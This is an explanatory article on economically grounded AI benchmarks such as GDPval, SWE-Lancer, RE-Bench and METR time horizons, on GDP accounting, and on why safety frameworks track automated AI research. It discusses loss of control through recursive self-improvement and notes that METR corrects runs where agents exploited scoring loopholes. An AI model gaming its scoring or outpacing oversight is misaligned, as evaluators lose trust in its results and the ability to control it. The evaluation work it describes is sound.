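# Economically Grounded Evaluations of AI Models: Testing Software Engineering and Paid Work, and the Use of GDP to Choose Tests

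## Economic evaluations of AI and the terms they use

An economically grounded evaluation tests AI models on tasks chosen, priced or weighted by their place in paid work. OpenAI released one of the most prominent, GDPval, in September 2025. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, because OpenAI drew the tasks from the industries that contribute most to GDP.

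*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), describes a GDPval task in which the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model receives an Excel sheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a price quotation. It has to search the web for the World Health Organization standards that the quotation must meet, then deliver the quotation as an Excel file.

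A professional from the relevant occupation then ranks the model's file against one that a human expert produced for the same request, without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that each comparison took over an hour on average. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and its win-or-tie rate also counts ties.

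GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim. In another, a government service representative has to write the text of an email answering a question about a Thrift Savings Plan.

### Benchmarks, agents and scaffolds

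GDPval is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare AI models. In many older benchmarks, a model had to give just one written answer. To prepare the quotation, a model has to open the price sheet, search the web, read what it finds, work out the prices and write a spreadsheet, and an early mistake spoils the later steps. An AI model that works through steps like these using tools is called an agent.

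The tools come from the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it a browser or a code runner, a memory of what it has done and repeated attempts. In the first GDPval runs, OpenAI's own models had web search and a tool for running code. The testers ran Anthropic's Claude through its consumer web app to include its new feature for creating files. Without web search, even the strongest model may miss the standards that the quotation has to meet. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, and Brand and Burnham warn that details of the scaffold can make large differences.

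GDPval is what evaluators call a one-shot test. The model gets one prompt, works alone and submits one set of files. It cannot ask the client for missing details or send a draft for comments. A test can be one-shot even if the agent takes dozens of steps to complete it.

### Occupations and tasks

An occupation is a set of tasks, and the difference between an occupation and a single task matters when interpreting these scores. The usual reference for the tasks in each occupation is O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, which its staff group into progressively broader activities, with 41 at the broadest level. According to the Department of Labor, the descriptions come from continuing surveys of workers and, for some jobs, from occupation experts.

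O*NET divides occupations into narrow tasks. It lists sixteen for counter and rental clerks, one of GDPval's 44 occupations, and Patwardhan and colleagues reproduce the full list. The tasks include computing charges, explaining rental fees, answering telephones, keeping records of transactions, inspecting and adjusting rental items, and allocating equipment to people taking part in sports. A model can do some of these tasks from a computer, but others require physical work.

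"Task" has two senses here. In O*NET, a task is a general statement about a job. For example, O*NET OnLine's entry for *Sales Representatives, Wholesale and Manufacturing, Technical and Scientific Products* includes "Quote prices, credit terms, or other bid specifications", which is close to what the medical-equipment assignment requires. In GDPval, a task is one particular piece of work, with a named client, a price sheet and a file to hand in. The evaluator treats this piece of work as a sample of the general statement, which is in turn treated as part of the occupation.

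The inference gets weaker at each of those steps. The same O*NET entry says that sales representatives also negotiate terms, visit establishments to find out what they need, keep customer records and contact new customers, so a model that wrote perfect quotations would cover only one line of the entry. Somebody also has to decide which task is needed. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before concluding that a legal brief is the right approach. For such reasons, Brand and Burnham hold that even very high scores would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. They expect people in these jobs to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them, much as has happened with programmers.

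The bundles also change, so a benchmark built on a list of them describes work as it stood at one date. Patwardhan and colleagues worked mainly from release 28.3 of the database. By August 2026 the Labor Department's contractors had published release 31.0, and O*NET's *What's New?* lists "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations in that release.

### GDP and value added

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, officially defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services produced within the United States. Including only final goods and services prevents double counting. BEA gives the example of a baker who buys eggs from a farmer and sells a birthday cake. Suppose the eggs cost $5, the cake sells for $40, and neither business buys anything else. Adding up all sales gives $45, which counts the eggs twice. Value added avoids this by subtracting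 from each business's sales what it bought from others. The farmer adds $5 and the baker $35, for a total of $40, the price of the cake.

The same quantity can be reached from the side of income. As BEA sets it out, for any industry:

value added = gross output − intermediate inputs
= compensation of employees + taxes on production and imports, less subsidies + gross operating surplus

Gross output is roughly sales, intermediate inputs are the goods and services an industry uses up, and gross operating surplus is mostly what the owners keep. Value added across all industries sums to GDP. Wages are only one part of value added, so an industry with expensive buildings or machines and few workers can add a lot to GDP while paying little for labor. Evaluators who choose occupations by wages can therefore end up with different tests from those who choose industries by value added.

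These identities also show that a GDPval task is linked to GDP only indirectly. The quotation enters GDP only through the equipment it helps to sell, because nobody buys the quotation itself. If the manufacturer has a model write it and then sells the same equipment at the same price, total value added doesn't change. Less of it goes to wages, and more goes to profit and to the company that supplies the model. GDP grows if the employee uses the time saved to produce something else that people buy, or if lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales.

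### Capability, use and output

GDPval measures what a model can do, which is separate from how much people use it and what that use adds to output. Patwardhan and colleagues warn in their paper's ethics statement that readers could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement. They list the gap between capability and adoption as one of the limits to keep in mind.

People with the same AI product can get very different amounts of use from it. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that the typical "power user" of ChatGPT draws on seven times as much computing power as the typical user, and applies the more advanced functions to a wider range of tasks. Computing power is a rough guide to how much work gets done. The company uses the term "capability overhang" to mean that models can already do more than most people ask of them.

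Using AI does not necessarily raise measured output. A February 2026 article in The Economist, reprinted by the Australian newspaper The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, cited research by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, who found that executives spent only about an hour and a half a week using AI. Nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity. This is a report of what managers noticed early in 2026, and they could easily have missed a small gain. Still, it would be odd to treat a high benchmark score from the same months as a measure of what firms had gained.

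A rising benchmark score is weak evidence that the economy has changed, but economic output is also hard to measure. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarizes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year. This spending counts in GDP because it is a market transaction. But chips keep getting more efficient, so each dollar buys more computing than before, and the amount of computing could grow even if spending stayed flat. A flat figure in the national accounts is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening.

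### From exam questions to paid work

OpenAI announced GDPval as the latest step in a progression of benchmarks, ordered more by kind of task than by date. The early benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, but each one changed what the score measured.

- **MMLU** (2020) consists of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects. Each question has a known answer, so the test is cheap to run and easy to repeat. Few people are paid to answer exam questions, however.
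- **SWE-bench** moved to software engineering, with bug-fixing tasks. Here the model had to repair a program, which employers do pay for, and evaluators could still check the result by running the code.
- **MLE-bench** and **PaperBench** turned to the work of AI developers themselves. MLE-bench has machine-learning engineering tasks such as training and analyzing models, and PaperBench starts from research papers.
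- **SWE-Lancer** (2025) brought in prices. Its tasks are freelance software projects with real payouts, which let its makers express a score in dollars. Their title puts the question as whether leading models could earn $1 million from such work.
- **GDPval** (September 2025) went from one trade to 44 occupations, among them nurses, lawyers, mechanical engineers and film editors.

GDPval covers more of the economy than SWE-Lancer, but its tasks are harder to price and grade. A SWE-Lancer project has the price a client agreed to pay, whereas GDPval estimates what each task is worth from the time it takes and the usual wage. GDPval also lacks an automatic check, because work such as a nursing care plan or slide deck has no single correct version. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their graders often weighed structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness.

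*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) also covers less than its name suggests. The first version of the paper used the phrase "real-world economically valuable tasks" without qualification. The abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations uses "economically valuable knowledge-work tasks" instead, which is more accurate. Both versions leave out manual labor and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, although GDP includes the value of all of these.

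### The OpenAI Charter

The idea of measuring AI against paid work predates all of these tests, though not their techniques. One source is OpenAI's Charter, which states the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted this definition that April, when the Charter was new.

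This definition of general intelligence refers to the labor market, whereas others refer to reasoning, learning or the range of human thought. Testing whether a system can "outperform humans" requires comparing it with people doing their jobs, as GDPval's graders do. Testing whether it does so at "most" work requires a common measure for nursing, law and bookkeeping, such as wages or value added. A one-shot test with full instructions provides little evidence of whether a system is "highly autonomous". GDP is also an imperfect measure of what is "economically valuable", since it rests largely on market transactions and leaves out, for instance, the unpaid care that people give their own families.

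It is hard to establish how directly the Charter led to GDPval. The paper does not list the Charter among its references, but OpenAI opened the announcement by stating its mission and describing the tasks as "economically valuable". The company has since put less weight on the definition, which Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, did not repeat when he restated the mission in *Our principles*.

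### Leading and lagging indicators

Patwardhan and colleagues give a more practical reason for testing capability directly. Economists usually measure AI's effect on the economy through adoption rates, usage patterns and the GDP growth they can attribute to AI. GDPval calls these lagging indicators because they change only after the effect they are meant to detect. It argues that capability is a leading indicator, one that changes beforehand, because people cannot use a model for work it cannot do, and they have to use it before it can affect output. A capability test can therefore show what may be coming before the other measures change.

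As historical evidence for the delay, the authors point to electricity, airplanes and computers, which took years or even decades to spread from invention through the whole economy. They attribute the wait to the regulatory, cultural and procedural changes that each required. Computers are the best-known case. According to The Economist's article in The Nightly, productivity growth disappointed for years after personal computers had become common, and sped up only once firms found business models that made full use of them. Much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s came from retail, where computers transformed logistics and inventory management, and much less came from Silicon Valley.

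A second advantage, mentioned more briefly in the paper, is that a benchmark result is easier to attribute to a cause than a change in GDP. GDP changes for many reasons at once, so isolating AI's effect takes a model of the economy and a number of assumptions. If a new AI model wins more comparisons than its predecessor on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and comparable graders, the model is the likely cause.

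The historical argument gives good grounds for not waiting for GDP, but it does not establish that capability scores predict changes in GDP or their timing. In that argument, the delay came from regulation, habits and procedures, and a test of finished files measures none of these. Thorough tests of computers before the 1990s could have shown that they were able to keep track of stock, but not in which decade shops would reorganize around them.

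## Why evaluators test machine-learning research, and what that leaves out

An evaluator who chose tasks by their weight in GDP would rarely test machine-learning research, because it employs very few people. Safety evaluators test it anyway because it produces AI models. A model that can design training runs, repair training code and interpret experiments can help build its successor, which may be even better at the same work. People in the field call this work AI R&D (research and development) and the process recursive self-improvement.

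### The case for watching AI research

The most worrying version of this process needs no new hardware. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, and they find algorithms that halve the computing power each researcher uses. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers. If the next halving takes less than twice as much research as the last one, it arrives sooner, and the rounds keep getting shorter as long as this stays true. If it takes more than twice as much, because the easy ideas have gone, progress slows down.

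Even some skeptics take this loop seriously. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe it in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay that mostly argues against the importance of automated research. They think runaway progress is about as likely as not if progress requires only research effort, but they doubt that research effort is enough.

Faster AI research is dangerous mainly because of the other risks it could bring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that it could make all the other threats the policy covers, including help with biological weapons, develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that new risks, including losing control of the AI system, could emerge faster than the company's oversight practices could identify them. Testing a model's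 ability to do AI research therefore gives some warning of many dangers at once, including ones nobody has a test for yet.

Companies already use their models this way. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the same day, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, which includes a section on pacing self-improvement. Pachocki hopes for a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

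Proposals to control the pace of AI development depend on measurement. A company or government that wants to keep self-improvement at a safe speed has to know how fast AI is improving itself, and know it early enough to act.

### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written down the point at which automated research would call for much stronger precautions. Google DeepMind's version is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company has one condition about the speed of progress and another about replacing human researchers.

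| Developer and version | Speed of progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Double the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
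| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI calls its level Critical, and either condition is enough to reach it. The framework then requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the lower level, High, when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding from November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold. It is the first model at that level OpenAI has released outside the company.

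Anthropic's doubling means two years' worth of progress in one year. In the company's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year, whereas doubling the gain itself would mean only 18-fold. Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, since doubling research inputs need not double the pace of research.

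In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, one of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The current threshold has no such early level, though the policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

No company defines its threshold as a benchmark score. The thresholds concern what happens inside the company, which a benchmark can only approximate. Google DeepMind says it may also use information about how much its own research has sped up, because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. Tests for misuse have to err on the side of caution, since outsiders who want to misuse a model may put more effort into elicitation (getting the model's best performance) than the evaluators did.

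Outsiders can't easily check internal evidence of this kind. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 with no external evaluators. It also objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months", and that the speed condition would let about three years' worth of progress build up before it took effect. That figure depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress, and seven months almost three years' worth. The objection that the condition takes effect too late is weaker against OpenAI's other condition, because the company might recognize a superhuman research agent before progress had sped up much.

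The critique would replace the speed condition with an outside measurement. Development would halt once an independent body judged that models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people two months, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This would be easier to verify, but someone would first have to build a longer test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes METR's measure as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the best models.

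### RE-Bench as a worked case

METR also built RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research engineering. It has seven environments, each with a written assignment that calls for about eight hours of work. Human experts attempted the same environments, so models' results can be compared with theirs.

A research engineering task might be, for example, to make a training script run faster without making the trained model worse. The agent reads the script, runs it to get a starting time, and measures which steps take longest. It then changes one of them, perhaps the way the script loads its data, and runs the script again. Some changes make no difference and others break the training, so most of the job is repeated guessing, running and checking. The evaluator can score the result without a panel of graders, which GDPval needs, by timing the final script and confirming that the trained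 model is still good enough.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles results for 37 models from METR's public logs, counting each result as a success or a failure. GPT-4o never succeeded. OpenAI's o3 succeeded 19% of the time, GPT-5 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 62%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97%, which leaves almost no room for later models to show improvement.

Progress was less smooth than those five figures suggest. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 25%, below the older GPT-5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3%, below the 9% scored by the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that preceded it. There are only seven environments, so each accounts for about 14 percentage points if all have equal weight, and trouble with one can move a model several places in the ranking. Scoring only success or failure also treats a script that is barely fast enough the same as one that runs in half the time.

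Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score on RE-Bench, but well after that, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. An eight-hour assignment does not test the first of these jobs, because the evaluator has already decided what is worth working on.

### What research benchmarks miss

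A harder benchmark would have to include longer and larger projects, which are expensive to run. Epoch AI names cost as one of two notable challenges in this area. AI research at realistic scale takes many graphics processors, and supplying them for a test is costly at some scales and impractical at others. An evaluator with a fixed budget can run many small experiments or a few realistic ones. The small experiments give a steadier average, but a model might do well on them and still fail at the scale where companies do their important work.

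Tests of machine-learning research are also hard to make realistic, because the most consequential AI research takes place inside the leading companies, where outsiders see little of it. Outside evaluators have to guess which tasks matter there and can easily end up testing methods the companies have already abandoned.

Even a perfectly realistic test of whether AI can do research independently could give a misleading picture of how much AI speeds up research. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that, for the time being, research will go faster if people and AI work together. Much of a research project depends on taste and new ideas, and nobody knows how to train models well for those. It is easier to train a model to turn instructions into code, fix small problems when an experiment fails to start, and notice anomalies in the data. A model with only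 these easier skills would fail a test of whole research projects, but researchers who used it could still try many more ideas in a week.

The 2025 essay therefore recommends measuring acceleration across the whole laboratory, which no public study was then known to have done. OpenAI has since published some studies that do. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the use of agents relative to the cost of human labor, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how many lines of code they change. According to Kahn, the company says that agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

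If the two kinds of work were interchangeable, that ratio would mean four times as much research as the humans could do alone. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures. Agents may also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Still, this kind of evidence is closer than RE-Bench to what the safety frameworks are about. Its main weakness is that each company chooses and reports its own figures.

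### Whether research skill carries over to other work

A benchmark of AI research could stand in for broader tests if models that did well at research also did well at everything else. *Slow takeoff* gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research first, and that until this effort stops producing gains, other abilities matter mainly for raising money and earning revenue. It predicts that for a year or two, public models will perform well below their potential on unrelated tasks because the best staff are working on models' research skills. Teachers and fiction writers would see little automation for a while and then a lot at once. In that case, research scores would overstate models' other abilities during this period and would not show when those abilities would catch up.

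Research tests may still be informative about other work, because models' scores in nominally different fields are highly correlated. Epoch AI relies on this correlation to combine many benchmarks into one index, and it offers two possible explanations. Models may have some general ability that improves everything they do, or companies may buy training data for each field separately and improve them all in every release. If models have a general ability, evaluators can infer a good deal about other work from a research test, but if companies are improving each field separately, the correlation will last only as long as they keep paying for every field.

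Epoch AI found that models got better at its puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers seem unlikely to have trained them on it. It is less clear how far this kind of improvement extends to work that is hard to check. Even when scores in two fields are correlated, rising together from one model to the next, one of them can stay far too low to be useful.

Epoch AI wants benchmarks for several abilities that could have large economic effects. A test of AI research would reveal little about some of them, such as guiding a less skilled technician through repairing a broken machine on a factory floor.

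### Erdil and Barnett on broad automation

Erdil and Barnett make the strongest economic argument for testing ordinary work. They accept that a technology able to automate all R&D would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth even if people used it for nothing else. But they don't think automating R&D would be its most valuable use.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence starts with US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About 0.8 percentage points of this came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that remains after economists account for changes in labor and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points a year to R&D that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett add roughly another 0.2 points for public R&D, using an estimate by the economists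 Fieldhouse and Mertens.

private R&D 0.2 + public R&D 0.2 = 0.4 points a year
0.4 ÷ 0.8 = half of total factor productivity growth
0.4 ÷ 1.9 = about a fifth of labor productivity growth

About half of labor productivity growth came from capital deepening (more or better equipment per worker). The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. About $5 trillion a year goes to capital investment, compared with $1 trillion to private R&D.

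Erdil and Barnett then compare elasticities, the percentage by which output grows when one input grows by 1%. Labor's elasticity is about 0.6, which they think is around five times that of R&D, so R&D's would be about 0.12. Measured effects could understate R&D's contribution, because much of its benefit goes to firms other than the one that paid for it. But Erdil and Barnett argue that even if R&D drove all growth in total factor productivity, which they consider an unsupported assumption, published estimates would imply an elasticity of about 0.3, half that of labor.

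These figures support a claim about automating whole categories of work, but they do not show where the first AI workers would be most useful. Erdil and Barnett also say that the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor in R&D, so the money that buys 1% more labor would buy 20% more research labor. If we ignore diminishing returns and the equipment that researchers need, the extra research labor would raise output by about 20 × 0.12 = 2.4%, compared with 0.6% for the same money spent on ordinary labor. The gain from research would come later, and much of it would go to other firms. But on these numbers, broad automation clearly wins only when there are enough AI workers to fill jobs everywhere, and research could be a better use of them while they are scarce.

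The essay has a separate answer to the self-improvement loop. AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need computing power. If the two inputs are complements, meaning that neither can fully replace the other, then adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon stops helping. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula, here with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, is:

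research output = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. As the number of AI researchers grows without limit, their term in the formula shrinks to zero, and research output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or about five times its original level. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no such ceiling.

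The authors acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. They use manufacturing because data exist for it, and conclude that a runaway loop is unlikely but not impossible. They also note that software libraries and early coding assistants automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. That evidence is now dated, because coding agents have improved a great deal since they wrote the essay. OpenAI now says its agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, though it also expects bottlenecks.

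Their last argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks O*NET lists for medical scientists require abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. GPT-4.5 found a similar pattern when they had it sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. By the time AI can do all of this research work, they argue, it will also be able to do most ordinary jobs, so companies and evaluators should pay more attention to ordinary jobs now.

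### Why AI research may still come first

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and doesn't involve handling tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett make a stronger argument when they say that researchers also need to manage long projects and work with other people. But many office jobs need those skills too, so their argument gives no reason to expect AI to automate office jobs before AI research.

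Several features of AI research favor early automation. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so an AI system that is expensive to run could pay for itself by doing their work before it could by doing a bookkeeper's. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in research than in a job like surgery, because a laboratory can discard nine bad ideas and keep the tenth. Few regulations require a human to do the work. AI companies also understand this job better than any other, and they have years of records of how their own staff do it.

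Automated research could also matter more than its share of economic output suggests. Faster progress in AI, chip design or military technology would change the balance of power between countries even if consumers saw little benefit for years, so competing governments might automate those fields first. Better chips would also allow more AI research, creating another feedback loop besides the one that runs on software alone.

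The two positions rest on different assumptions. Erdil and Barnett's claim that most economic value will come from broad automation assumes that R&D will remain a modest source of growth, as it has been in the past. Their case against a runaway loop separately assumes that computing power limits AI research about as tightly as capital limits manufacturing. Someone who wants to test AI research first can accept all the historical evidence on productivity growth, and needs to assume only a reasonable chance that AI research will be automated early and that this will speed up AI progress by more than society can handle.

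### Value and danger as reasons for choosing a test

Most of the disagreement about which tests to run comes from treating economic value and danger as the same reason to test. Erdil and Barnett estimate where AI will add the most to output, and conclude that ordinary abilities are probably more important to track. The safety frameworks start from severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause such harm and the risk is measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. These criteria don't include a capability's share of GDP. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, although such help adds nothing desirable to GDP.

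If Erdil and Barnett are right that a runaway loop is unlikely, an evaluator who ranks tasks by expected output could reasonably give AI research a small weight, though a big enough gain from such a loop could still raise that weight. For an evaluator trying to prevent an irreversible loss of control, even a 10% chance would be a strong reason to keep measuring how well models do AI research.

Testing whether a model is dangerous also requires different methods from testing whether it is useful. Evaluators looking for danger want the model's best performance, so they give it good tools, plenty of computing power and many attempts, because one success may be enough to cause harm. Usefulness depends on how the model performs in typical use, how often somebody has to correct it, and what it costs compared with an employee. A model that solves a research problem once in 20 attempts could concern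 a safety team but be no use to a firm that needs its invoices right every time.

Broad tests also have uses besides measuring value. Erdil and Barnett expect automation to displace large numbers of workers well before AI transforms science, and governments have reason to want warning of that. Broad automation could also remove the limit that is supposed to stop the self-improvement loop. If that limit is computing power, AI can help make more chips, but Erdil and Barnett say this would require deploying AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that supply it. An evaluator who cares only about self-improvement would then still need to know how well AI performs in chip factories, which RE-Bench does not test.

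## General software engineering as a measure of capability

AI research and the rest of the economy both use ordinary software engineering. Banks, hospitals and game studios pay people to write and repair programs, and AI companies need the same skills to write the code that trains models and to find out why it crashed. An evaluator can therefore use one set of software tasks to learn something about both a model's usefulness and its danger, though it is less clear how much the scores mean outside software. A computer can also check much of the work by running the code, whereas GDPval's graders needed over an hour for each comparison.

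### METR's reasons for testing software

METR, which built RE-Bench, also bases its best-known measure mainly on software tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher, gave three reasons in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. First, METR worries most about AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up, and that threat depends on how good they are at software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Second, AI developers concentrate on these fields, so a software test measures something they are trying to improve. Third, software is easier to test, because METR's staff are software engineers themselves and can write a program that checks whether code works, but not one that decides whether a short story is good.

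Rein considers the argument from developers' attention the sketchiest of the three. It faces the same objection as tests of AI research, that a score in the field where companies put most of their effort will overstate models' ability elsewhere. Rein conceded that this was "basically a legitimate concern". But the training methods that work for code may be general. If so, companies could apply them to other fields fairly easily once they had a commercial reason to.

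An evaluator watching for automated AI research can tolerate a software engineering test that overstates models' skill at bookkeeping, but that overstatement could be the largest error in an estimate of AI's effect on paid work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a human. Models reach the ceiling on ordinary benchmarks within a few years, so comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 meant comparing scores on different tests. Measuring tasks by human working time puts them all on a common scale.

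*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes it, the first version had 170 tasks from three sources:

- **Software Atomic Actions (SWAA)** are very short tasks, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023. One asks which of several files is likely to contain a password, and the right answer is the file called "credentials".
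- **HCAST**, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplies most of the longer tasks. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and similar work.
- **RE-Bench** contributes its eight-hour research assignments.

In a typical task of medium difficulty, the model gets a table with 50 or 100 rows and has to write a script of 20 or 30 lines to process it. An experienced data scientist might need a few minutes for this and a junior one up to half an hour. At the hard end, the model gets a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) are in scrambled order, and has to repair it.

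METR then measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

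These workers start the task without already knowing the code. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace two hours of that employee's day.

METR leaves out the failed attempts. Rein explains that people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as never having used a particular tool, or giving up early to try for a bonus on an easier task. But in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

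The AI agent tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a loophole in the scoring, and correct those results. Then METR fits a curve to each model's passes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its modelling assumptions, where *p* is the probability of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the curve:

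p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With natural logarithms, this is the same as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. The formula then predicts:

30-minute task: 1 / (1 + ¼) = 80%
2-hour task: 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%
8-hour task: 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

This model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If β were 0.6, the curve would be flatter, and the 80% horizon would fall to about 12 minutes with the 50% horizon still at two hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in reliability.

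METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives similar tasks less weight. For example, each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/√16, or a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

It is an open question why success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The probability of success would then halve each time the task grew by one horizon length, and the model in the example would complete an eight-hour task only (½)⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, instead of 20%. METR found that its own curve fitted the data better, but Rein told AXRP that the better fit might not outweigh the appeal of a simpler model.

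### What the number means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses such a model for one kind of job may find that it nearly always works or nearly always fails.

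Equal steps on METR's logarithmic scale differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. For AI models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

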